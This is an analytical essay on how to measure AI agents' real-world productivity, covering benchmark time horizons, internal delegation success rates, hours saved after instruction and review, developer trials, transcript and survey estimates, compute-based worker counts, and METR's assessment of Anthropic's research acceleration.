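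The *Remote Labor Index*, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, has 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, architectural designs and video games. Half took more than 11.5 hours. Reviewers judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects and GPT-5 on 1.7%.

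GPT-5 is one of the few models with results on both benchmarks and on METR's tasks, which makes it useful for comparison even though it is more than a year old.

| Test | Typical human time | GPT-5's result | Success rate from its METR curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* | 7 h | roughly 40% | 28% |
| *Remote Labor Index* | 11.5 h | 1.7% | 20% |

People judged the results on both benchmarks, yet GPT-5 did better than its METR curve on *GDPval* and far worse on the freelance projects. Human judgment alone therefore doesn't explain why AI systems often do worse outside tests. *GDPval* mostly asks for documents, spreadsheets and slides, and supplies the files needed to make them. Freelance projects often require a large product, such as a playable game, whose many parts have to work together.

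The standards differ too. An expert can prefer an AI's report to a professional's and still send both back for changes, so a win on *GDPval* doesn't mean the work would be accepted. But an animation that a client rejects may need only an hour of repair. No single reduction factor converts METR's horizons into horizons for paid work, so an employer should look for a test that resembles both the work and the way the firm would judge it.

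### What OpenAI and Google found among their own staff

AI companies can study real work directly, because their employees hand tasks to agents every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how much staff use agents, where researchers spend their time, how much code they change and how many experiments they run. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set.

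Naam makes the most detailed comparison with benchmarks, using 80% horizons. Naam puts the 80% horizon of the best model on 1 September 2026 at 26.7 hours on METR's scale, and calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

OpenAI's 12-minute figure and the 46% success rate that The Rundown AI reports for tasks of two to four hours also give a rough success curve, if they describe similar models and tasks. The curve has a slope b of about 0.4 and a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, which is about eleven times the 80% horizon. On METR's tasks, the 50% horizon is usually four to six times the 80% horizon, so agents at OpenAI seem to fail unusually often on short tasks. This may be because employees leave out details that a colleague would know, which can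 make a ten-minute job fail as easily as a three-hour one.

Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development inside the company. It also found that AI is automating some parts of that research, with people still involved. Both findings are consistent with a short internal horizon.

### How Naam matched the measures

Naam's best-known ratios, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, compare the internal figures with benchmark horizons for the same models. The other comparisons use either the strongest model of the time or the original *AI 2027* scenario, a forecast from 2025. The last column assumes that the internal figures are 12 and 9 minutes throughout.

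| Compared with the internal 80% horizon | Ratio for OpenAI | Ratio for Google | Benchmark or forecast horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, converted from its benchmark scores | 33 | 41 | 6 to 7 h |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 | 17 to 22 h |
| Strongest model on 1 September | 133 | 177 | 26.7 h |

For all the benchmark horizons in the table, Naam used estimates converted from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not direct METR measurements. The index rises roughly in a straight line while horizons double, so adding a given number of index points always multiplies the estimated horizon by the same factor. If five points were worth one doubling, a model that gained five points from skills unrelated to long tasks would get an estimated horizon twice as long as it should.

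METR's November update provides a check on the conversion. METR's 50% time horizons are usually four to six times as long as its 80% horizons, so 26.7 hours at 80% success implies roughly 107 to 160 hours at 50%. If the work week reported for GPT-6 Astra is a 50% figure, the conversion for the strongest model is probably about three or four times too high. The same check supports the first row, where 6 to 7 hours at 80% implies 24 to 42 hours at 50%. The ratios of 33 and 41 are therefore much more credible than the ones above 100.

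Even the smaller ratios partly compare different things. METR times newcomers to a project, whereas OpenAI seems, from the wording of its 46% figure, to count the time its own researchers would need. In METR's own repository, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the project. If the same factor applied here, the ratio of 33 would shrink to between two and seven. The correction is probably smaller, because METR's test tasks need less context.

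Critics have also told Naam that some delegated tasks may be impossible. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault in another company's software, or to find an effect that doesn't exist. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall (0.80 / 0.85). The log-odds of 94% are 2.77, twice those of 80%, and with a slope of 0.6 that cuts the 80% horizon to a fifth of its length. The 50% horizon falls only to two-thirds. If more than 20% of the tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

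If context accounted for a fivefold difference and impossible tasks for another, together they would explain a ratio of 25, which is most of the gap for OpenAI. Nobody outside the companies can say whether either effect is that large. Whatever the cause, a researcher who delegates a job at OpenAI gets the internal success rate, and anyone who plans that researcher's week around METR's horizon will be badly wrong. Naam makes a strong case against using the chart that way. The ratios are weaker evidence for the claim in the article's title that the charts are wrong, because METR already says that its horizons do not describe most jobs.

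Naam's figures also come from only two companies. Anthropic has published less about its internal work, and critics have suggested it may be far ahead of the others.

### A constant lag or a widening gap

Defenders of METR's chart often accept that its time horizons are too long for real work but say that the growth rate is still right. If the horizon for real work is always one thirty-third of the benchmark horizon, both double at the same pace, and real work reaches each horizon a fixed time after the benchmark does. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which means a delay of 18 months at the latest reported pace of 3.6 months per doubling, or almost three years at the long-run pace of seven months. Epoch AI similarly gives more weight to the doubling time than to the current horizon.

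Witkin replies that the errors differ across tasks. Public solutions raise scores on some tasks and not others, and real experts might save far more time on the long tasks than on the short ones. Lower human times for the long tasks would compress the scale and lengthen the doubling time. ErnestScribbler partly answers this with the finding that doubling times move by less than 10% when the human times change. But that check didn't cover public solutions or the suspicion that stronger baseliners did the harder tasks. No reanalysis of METR's tasks can show how fast AI is improving at work unlike them.

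Chess shows that steady progress in one field does not have to spread to others. Epoch AI cites a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that gives chess computers of the early 1990s time horizons of hours or days. The conversion from chess ratings to hours is speculative, but those computers clearly were not doing a day's office work a few years later.

The evidence from more relevant work is mixed. Success rose at a similar pace on METR's messier and cleaner tasks, and horizons in visual computer use were far shorter than in software but doubled about as fast. Both findings support a constant lag. In METR's merge study, however, maintainers' acceptance of AI code rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than automatic scores, a result that METR considers only suggestive. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than expected from the benchmark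 trend.

The gap between benchmark scores and the horizon at work could widen if companies keep training mainly on tasks that programs can check. It could also close quickly, without much change in the underlying models, if they give agents better access to a firm's documents and conversations.

Starting from Naam's figures for OpenAI, the two views soon lead to very different forecasts.

| 80% horizon | Now | After 4 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
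|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, doubling every 3.6 months | 6 h 36 min | 14 h | 67 h | 670 h |
| Work, with a constant lag | 12 min | 26 min | 2 h | 20 h |
| Work, doubling every 7 months | 12 min | 18 min | 39 min | 2 h 9 min |

The two forecasts for work differ by less than a factor of 1.5 after four months, which is about the length of Naam's comparison from June to October. A difference that small could easily go undetected in an internal estimate. The forecasts differ by a factor of three after a year and by a factor of more than nine after two years.

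Waiting longer won't settle the question if the delegated tasks keep changing. Suppose that in June researchers delegate only routine two-hour jobs, and agents complete 60% of them. By October agents complete 80% of the routine jobs, so researchers also start delegating harder two-hour jobs, and agents complete 20% of those. If half the jobs are now the harder kind, the overall success rate has fallen to 50% even though the agents have improved.

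A company could avoid this by saving a random sample of real tasks, with the files and instructions as they were at the time, and running several generations of models on them. The sample should include tasks that staff considered delegating but kept for themselves. This would give a growth rate without a two-year wait. The same models would also have to attempt METR's tasks, so that nobody needs to convert scores from a general index.

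The judges should not know which model produced each result, and should also judge some human work, as the maintainers did in the merge study. A colleague should attempt a sample of the tasks that every model failed, to find out how many are impossible. The company would also need to time both insiders and newcomers on some of the tasks. If the log-odds of success at each task length then rose as fast on the saved tasks as on METR's, and the two curves had similar slopes, the gap would be a constant lag. If the log-odds rose more slowly on the saved tasks, the gap would be widening.

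## From accepted work to human hours saved

A company may know how often its staff accept an agent's work without knowing how many hours the agent saves, because people still spend time explaining each task, checking the results and dealing with failures.

### When delegation pays

Let H be a task's human time for the person who would otherwise do it. Instructing the agent takes that person a time i, reviewing the result takes r, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the agent fails, the person notices during the review and does the whole task by hand. The average time per task is then:

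time with AI = i + r + (1 − p)H

Without AI the task takes H, so the saving is:

hours saved = pH − (i + r)

Delegation pays only if pH is greater than i + r, which means that the success rate has to be above (i + r)/H.

| Human time | Success rate | Instruction and review | Average time with AI | Time saved | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 h | 50% | 1 h | 3 h | 1 h | 25% |
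| 4 h | 80% | 1 h | 1 h 48 min | 2 h 12 min | 25% |
| 10 min | 50% | 6 min | 11 min | −1 min | 60% |

Counting only the human time of the successful work (pH) would put the savings at 2 hours, 3 hours 12 minutes and 5 minutes. The error is worst for the short task, because writing instructions and reading a result take a few minutes even for a small job. Even an agent that never failed would save only four minutes on that task.

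Whether delegation saves time can depend on whose time H measures. If instruction and review take an hour, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time saves an average of 2 hours 12 minutes for a newcomer who would need four hours to do the task, but adds an average of 12 minutes for an engineer who would need one hour.

A failure can take less of the person's time than the formula assumes. If the person can repair a failed four-hour task in one hour instead of starting again, delegating at a 50% success rate saves two and a half hours instead of one. A failure can also take more time, for example if the person spends an hour trying to fix the agent's work before giving up. Time spent waiting for the agent reduces the savings too if the person can't do anything useful meanwhile.

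Retrying a failed task often doesn't help much. When GPT-5 failed a task near its time horizon, a second attempt would have succeeded only about one time in six, because many of the failures were on tasks it never completed. For a four-hour task, a second attempt therefore replaces 40 minutes of human work on average, and it saves time only if the extra instruction and review take less than that.

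### Missed errors and the cost of checking

So far the reviewer has caught every failure. Suppose instead that the reviewer misses a share m of them, and that each missed failure later costs C hours to find and put right. The average time becomes:

time with AI = i + r + (1 − p)[(1 − m)H + mC]

If the reviewer misses a quarter of the failures and each missed failure leads to 20 hours of extra work, the saving on the four-hour task at 80% success falls from 2 hours 12 minutes to 1 hour 24 minutes. At 50% success, a one-hour saving becomes a one-hour loss.

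This is why some work needs success rates of 98% or more. Suppose nobody can check the four-hour task, instructions take half an hour, and a failure wastes a month of work (167 hours). Delegation then saves time on average only if the agent fails on less than about 2% of attempts. People also make mistakes that reviewers miss, so a fair comparison would add the time lost to those mistakes to the time the work takes without AI.

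Checking can take nearly as long as doing the work. To check the translation of a contract, a lawyer has to read both versions line by line, and the only way to check some data analyses is to repeat them. If a four-hour job needs half an hour of instruction and three and a half hours of checking, even an agent that always succeeds saves nothing. Computer-checked mathematical proofs, by contrast, take almost no human time to check. If such a proof would take a person 100 hours and stating the problem takes one hour, delegation saves time on average at any success rate above 1%.

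AI agents have made code review more work for software teams. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. The French article *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, apparently about the same study, reports a 49% increase in review times. If that figure includes time spent waiting for a reviewer, the time reviewers spent working may have risen by more or less than 49%.

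The reviewer is often a colleague, so one person saves time while another spends it checking. If an engineer saves an hour on a change that takes two colleagues an extra 20 minutes each to review, the firm saves only 20 minutes. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), based on a survey of a company's technical staff, notes that its question about hours saved leaves out time spent on colleagues' AI-generated material. When respondents described what made agents burdensome to use, 21% mentioned prompting and steering, and 18% mentioned verifying the output, which for some took more time than they had saved.

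People may also get worse at checking when an agent has written everything. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students program a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code, and the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent group finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own code. Those who accepted edits automatically tended to understand the least. All the students then extended their programs without the agent. The agent group did only slightly better, although they started from better code. The students used GPT-4.1, which is much weaker than today's models, but a better model would not make people read its code more carefully.

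### Why doubling the horizon does not double the saving

On a success curve with a typical slope (b = 0.6), doubling an agent's time horizon adds 0.6 to its log-odds of success on every task. The table shows the effect on a four-hour task that needs an hour of instruction and review.

| Agent's 50% horizon | Success rate on the task | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 h | 35% | 25 min |
| 4 h | 50% | 1 h |
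| 8 h | 65% | 1 h 35 min |
| 16 h | 77% | 2 h 4 min |
| 32 h | 86% | 2 h 26 min |

The first doubling of the horizon more than doubles the saving, because the agent started only a little above the break-even rate. The second adds another 35 minutes, and each later doubling adds less than the one before. No agent can save more than three hours unless instruction and review get shorter. When the horizon grows eightfold, from 4 hours to 32, the saving grows by a factor of about two and a half.

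A longer horizon also makes longer tasks worth delegating. If a 16-hour task needs four hours of instruction and review, delegating it to an agent with a four-hour horizon loses 18 minutes, while delegating it to one with a 16-hour horizon saves four hours. People who mostly work on long projects may therefore gain a lot when the horizon doubles, while those with many small jobs gain very little.

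In a January 2026 note, METR expects that an AI needing half as many human interventions will fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer. If ten six-minute interventions become five ten-minute ones, the total time spent on them falls only from 60 minutes to 50.

### Randomized trials of developer speed

A randomized trial measures the hours saved without estimates of p, i or r. Researchers randomly choose which tasks people may do with AI, then compare how long the two groups of tasks take. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that developers in several earlier trials finished tasks 21 to 56% faster with AI.

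METR's 2025 trial found the opposite, a slowdown of 19% with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. According to its abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects on which they had worked for five years on average. When AI was allowed, they mainly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. One possible reason for the slowdown, based on the delegation formula, is that these developers knew their projects so well that H was short, while explaining the project to a model still took time.

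The trial's result is dated because the models it used are several generations old. It also covers only the tasks that developers chose to submit. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back important or daunting tasks to avoid doing them without AI, and large open-ended ones because they were hard to fit into the study.

This problem became much worse in the follow-up, which began in August 2025. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. Tasks took those ten 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new recruits, the reduction was 4% (interval: 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

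METR thinks the true savings were probably larger than it measured. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged others. Between 30 and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

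Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take two hours by hand and 1 hour 48 minutes with AI, and two more that each take 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. One participant gave 20 hours versus two as an example of the tasks he avoided submitting. If the developer submits only the eight small tasks, the measured reduction in time is 10%. Across all ten tasks, the reduction is 67%, provided the developer would have done the two long ones by hand without AI.

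*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tried to correct for the missing tasks and developers. Using assumptions chosen to favor high speedups, it estimated a speedup of about 20%. But it filled the gaps with effects observed in the trial, so it can't rule out much larger savings on tasks that nobody submitted.

Researchers can stop people from choosing their tasks by giving everyone the same one. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

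This measures the gain from a newer model over an older one, not how long the task would take without AI. It is also a pilot with a single task, which is unusually easy to check because anyone can run the program and time it. The speedup could be much smaller on tasks where most of the human time goes into reviewing.

An even newer trial randomized people instead of tasks. In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), 400 social scientists got access to the coding agent Claude Code. Over six months, they started 14% more empirical projects than a control group but did not submit or post more papers. Randomizing people meant that participants could not hold back tasks, but Anthropic could not stop the control group from using AI. A quarter of the control group used AI to clean data, compared with 34% of those given Claude Code, so the trial probably understates the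 difference between using AI and not using it. The count of projects also can't be converted into hours.

### Estimates from transcripts

Companies already have records of their staff's conversations with AI agents, and studying these is much cheaper than running a trial. METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. It used an AI judge to estimate, from a summary of each transcript, how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts of the work. METR then divided the estimate by the time the staff member actually spent. The resulting factor ranged from about 1.5 for one person to about 13 for another.

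METR measured the time spent by counting every ten-minute window in which the person typed at least one message. This method can overcount by including a full ten minutes when someone types one line and turns to other work, and it can undercount by leaving out half an hour that someone spends reading code without typing. The undercounting omits the checking time that matters most in the delegation formula.

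METR compared the judge's estimates with 34 estimates by staff. The judge was usually within a factor of two or three, and in most cases too high. It tended to count a task as successful when the user left without complaining, and it could miss that a later session had undone the work. When several staff members estimated their own speedup for a few days, all gave lower figures than the judge's estimates implied.

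METR therefore treats the factors as a soft upper bound. The factors cover only tasks for which people chose to use Claude Code, including some that they would never have done by hand. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours in meetings and four hours coding, four times as fast as without AI. The day's output would have taken 20 hours without AI, so the overall factor is 2.5. But if the researcher's day before AI was also half coding and half meetings, the work of that earlier day would now take five hours, and the factor is only 1.6. METR (2026) explains in a separate note that the gain in the value of someone's work should normally lie between two such figures.

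The person with the highest factor ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. Trials in which people do one task at a time would miss savings from running agents in parallel. Transcripts capture those savings but can't show whether the extra work was worth doing.

Epoch AI also used AI judges to estimate how much engineering time the code in OpenAI's Codex project would have taken without AI. It calls the implied saving an upper bound, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

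### What people report about themselves

Surveys are the cheapest method, but respondents have to imagine how a month of work would have gone without AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked instead how much more valuable their work had become, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

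These answers are probably too high. In the 2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see public results for only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who like AI may have been more willing to do so.

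Published surveys generally report larger gains than field experiments, but METR warns that the two are hard to compare because most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys came later, when the models were better. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found the same problem in research on AI coding assistants, where studies define and measure productivity in too many different ways to support a simple general answer.

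### One week measured three ways

The methods can give very different estimates for the same person. Suppose an engineer works with an agent for 12 hours in a week. The engineer spends eight of those hours on necessary work that would have taken 15 hours by hand. They spend the other four building an interactive dashboard that would have taken 20 hours by hand and that they would never have built without AI. Colleagues spend three extra hours reviewing the necessary work.

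| Method | What it compares | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|
| Survey: "three times as fast" | 36 h of work done in 12 h | 24 h |
| Transcripts, with an accurate judge | 35 h of work done in 12 h | 23 h |
| Trial, if the engineer submits only tasks worth doing by hand if necessary | 9 h of work done in 7 h | 2 h |
| Necessary work, including colleagues' time | 15 h of work done in 8 h, plus 3 h of review | 4 h |

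The survey and the transcripts overstate the saving about sixfold, mostly because of the dashboard. The trial finds only half of the saving, because the engineer kept the necessary tasks on which AI helped most out of it. A trial can also overstate the saving if it doesn't count the time colleagues spend on reviews, as this one doesn't, or if its fixed task suits AI unusually well.

To get the figure in the last row, a firm could draw a random sample of finished tasks and ask the engineer's manager which of them the team would have done without AI. Engineers with similar experience could then do some of those tasks without AI, while the firm logs the time that everyone, including reviewers, spends on the AI versions. The firm should pay these engineers well, since METR's experience suggests that few will volunteer to work without AI.

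## Counting AI workers in person-years

The largest human-labor equivalents are usually calculated from computing power rather than from hours saved at work. For example, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027, a leading AI company will be able to use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Such a figure describes how much work the chips could do if people gave them suitable tasks. Unlike a figure for hours saved, it doesn't subtract the time people spend instructing the AI and checking its work.

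### From chips to workers

The usual recipe is:

workers = (computing capacity per day ÷ computation per task) × human time per task ÷ 8 hours

The part in brackets is the number of tasks the chips can do in a day. Multiplying it by human time gives hours of human work, and dividing those hours by eight gives the number of workers.

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) applied a version of this method to GPT-5. It measured output in tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, which are on average a little shorter than a word. It estimated that OpenAI's chips could perform about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day for users. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which allows 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A second estimate, based on the number and length of ChatGPT's messages, came to about 20 trillion. Combining the two gave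 a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

The harder question is how many tokens equal a day of human work.

| Conversion | One worker's day | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed, at 380 words a minute | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| Tokens GPT-5 uses on METR's tasks | 800,000 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Computation in a human brain | 10¹⁵ operations a second | 100,000 |

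Denain and colleagues combined the first two conversions into an estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. They mention the third only because others have used it.

The first conversion depends on how fast people are assumed to think. AI 2027 forecasts a million copies working at 500 words a second and treats that as 50 times human speed, which implies that people think at 600 words a minute. At Epoch AI's figure of 380 words a minute, the same copies would be 79 times as fast as people and would count as 79 million workers instead of 50 million.

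The 7 million workers also represent capacity that was already in use. The 19 trillion tokens are roughly what GPT-5 was producing for its users, so OpenAI would have had to stop serving those users to put all 7 million workers on other tasks. The number is out of date, since it describes the chips and model of autumn 2025, but the method is still in use.

### How the count moves

A hypothetical company shows how sensitive this method is to its inputs. The company's chips produce 20 trillion tokens a day, and its model uses 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person one hour. The chips can do 40 million such tasks a day, which equals the work of 5 million people working eight hours each. Each row below changes one input and leaves the others alone.

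| Change | Workers |
|---|---|
| None | 5 million |
| The model uses 100,000 tokens per task | 25 million |
| The model uses 1 million tokens per task | 2.5 million |
| Half of the attempts fail and produce nothing useful | 2.5 million |
| An insider would need 12 minutes for the task instead of an hour | 1 million |
| The company keeps 90% of the tokens for its chat users | 500,000 |
| The chips run every day of the year, and a person-year is 2,000 hours | 7.3 million |

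Two analysts can easily disagree by a factor of 100 about the number of AI workers without either making a mistake. One assumes that a task uses 100,000 tokens, that the AI never fails, and that a newcomer would need an hour to do the same work, and gets 25 million workers. The other assumes a million tokens, a 50% success rate, and the 12 minutes an insider would need, and gets 250,000.

The count also depends on the length of the tasks. On the Project Euler problems that Holmes and Schmitt studied, GPT-5.4 used about 22% fewer tokens per human hour with each doubling of human time. If the same held for the invented company, basing the count on eight-hour tasks instead of one-hour tasks would roughly double the number of workers. But the model would also fail more often on the longer tasks, which would lower the count.

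No version of the recipe covers work that the AI can't do. Denain and colleagues warn that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million people, because people do many things that GPT-5 could not do with any amount of computing power. Newer models still have this problem. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of six leading models tested in November 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch's standard for an employee on real tasks from Epoch's own work.

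### Why a project can't use them all

Person-years add up correctly as a measure of cost, but they measure progress only when the work can be divided. When a hospital replaces its patient records system, someone has to decide what the new system must do before anyone can configure it, and nurses can't test it until it works. Even with a million workers available, testing couldn't begin on the first day.

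Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an operating system at IBM in the 1960s, observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The newcomers take up the time of those who know the project, and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with. Five people form 10 pairs, ten people form 45, and a hundred people form 4,950.

AI agents avoid some of these problems. Once an agent has read the hospital's documents, the hospital can copy it along with everything it has read, so the copies need no training. Coordination is harder to avoid. If two copies change the same part of the system at once, someone has to reconcile their versions. The copies also take their questions to the same few managers, and adding copies doesn't add managers to answer them.

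Copies of one model also tend to share their errors. Suppose ten people check the rules for transferring old records, and each has a 60% chance of noticing a given fault. If they work independently, all ten will miss it only about once in 10,000 times. But if a model always notices the same 60% of faults and never notices the rest, ten copies will miss 40% of the faults, and so will a million. Real models fall between these extremes, and people with the same training share blind spots too. Still, a headcount gives the millionth copy the same weight as the first, which greatly overstates its value for checking and for any task where the aim is to find an idea the others missed.

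### What copies can do that staff cannot

A headcount can also understate what AI contributes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that automated researchers could work in parallel, around the clock and much faster than people, as long as there is computing power to run them.

Counting in person-years treats one AI copy that thinks 50 times as fast as a person as equal to 50 people. This undervalues the copy when each step of the work depends on the last. If such a piece of reasoning would take one person 50 weeks, the copy finishes it in a week, while 50 people would take longer because they can't work on the steps at the same time.

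If one agent learns how the hospital's pharmacy codes its drugs, it can copy its note to every other agent within seconds, whereas human staff would need a training course. One model can also handle the privacy law, the database and the letter to patients, work that would otherwise pass between three departments, each with a queue.

### The slowest part of the work

Even very fast workers can't speed up the parts of a project that they don't do. If AI makes a share s of the original time k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then:

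speedup = 1/((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose the hospital's project would take ten months without AI. Six of these go to configuring, programming and writing manuals, which AI speeds up tenfold. The other four go to negotiations with the supplier, approvals and a trial on one ward. With AI, the project takes 4.6 months, a speedup of about 2.2 (s = 0.6, k = 10). If AI did its part instantly, the project would still take four months, and the speedup would be 2.5.

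Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs with extra processors. A manager can usually speed up a project more by raising s than by raising k. If AI could do nine of the ten months' work ten times as fast, the speedup would be 5.3, more than twice the speedup from AI that does six months' work instantly.

In practice, people change how they do a project when part of it becomes faster, and the formula ignores this. If programming takes much less time, the hospital can simulate the ward trial first and then run a shorter real one. The trial then takes less than the four months the formula assumes, so the formula's answer is too low.

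### Ten times the labor, the same computers

Economists describe such adaptation with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. AI research has two main inputs, labor and the computing power for experiments. With plenty of labor, researchers can choose their experiments more carefully and write code that wastes less computing power, but they still need to run some experiments.

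If L is labor, C is computing power, both inputs have equal weights and σ is the elasticity, research output is:

output = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 1 this formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, in which output is √L × √C. Suppose L rises from 1 to 10 while C stays at 1. With Cobb–Douglas, output rises to √10, or about 3.2. With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8.

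| Substitution | 10 times the labor | 100 times | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Poor (σ = 0.5) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Moderate (Cobb–Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| Perfect | 5.5 | 50.5 | no limit |

The row for poor substitution gives the same numbers as the bottleneck formula with s = 0.5. The choice of σ matters little when labor increases slightly, but for a hundredfold increase it determines whether output doubles or grows tenfold. Headcounts estimated from chips imply very large increases in labor, so any output predicted from them depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured well.

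Kwa (2026) applied this kind of model to data from Anthropic. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on code. With Cobb–Douglas, eight times the code then makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. If research progress depends on labor to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45, as Ryan Greenblatt has suggested, research speeds up by a factor of 1.8.

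Kwa found that the 2.8 figure hardly changes for elasticities between 0.5 and 2. If code were of little use without more of the other work, researchers would have shifted their time to that work, and would have needed an enormous speedup per hour to produce eight times as much code. The data are also evidence against a strict bottleneck, because if code had to grow in proportion to work that AI doesn't speed up, researchers could have produced at most twice as much code.

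Both arguments assume that researchers write only code that is worth their time. The quantity of code may also be misleading. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI (interval 1.2 to 2.6). If the same is true at Anthropic and AI helps less with important code, the 2.8 falls to about 2. Kwa's best guess is 2.5, and some colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis.

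### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, starts instead with the pace of progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and held about 15 interviews.

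The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean that 1.9 is too high, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

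METR's conclusion that the pace has roughly doubled covers only capabilities on well-specified tasks. AP (2026) reported more broadly that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year ago. METR did not find that Anthropic finishes models in half the time, or that the models' usefulness in messy work is growing twice as fast. The ratio also assumes that ten points represent the same improvement anywhere on the index, but, as Lewis argues, nobody knows whether this is true.

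A slow starting period could also inflate the ratio, and METR lists this as a possible source of error. Epoch AI provides some evidence against the period having been slow. It found that progress on its index had already sped up by about 90% around April 2024, so most of METR's comparison period was fast by historical standards, at least for the industry as a whole.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check this finding. Anthropic also redacted estimates of algorithmic progress and key intermediate measures. It said the information could help other developers move faster, which is plausible, since rivals would benefit from knowing what does and doesn't slow down a leading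 lab.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private statements about how much AI was speeding up its research. In August the company said publicly that the speedup was significant but not yet twofold. Its private report gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. The public statement was accurate, but it would have been more informative to say the speedup was about twofold.

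### Labor multipliers and acceleration factors

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, so only part of the factor of two counts toward AI's acceleration factor. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without that contribution would be 1.2, and the acceleration factor is 2/1.2, or about 1.7. Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period, so this figure counts only the help added since then.

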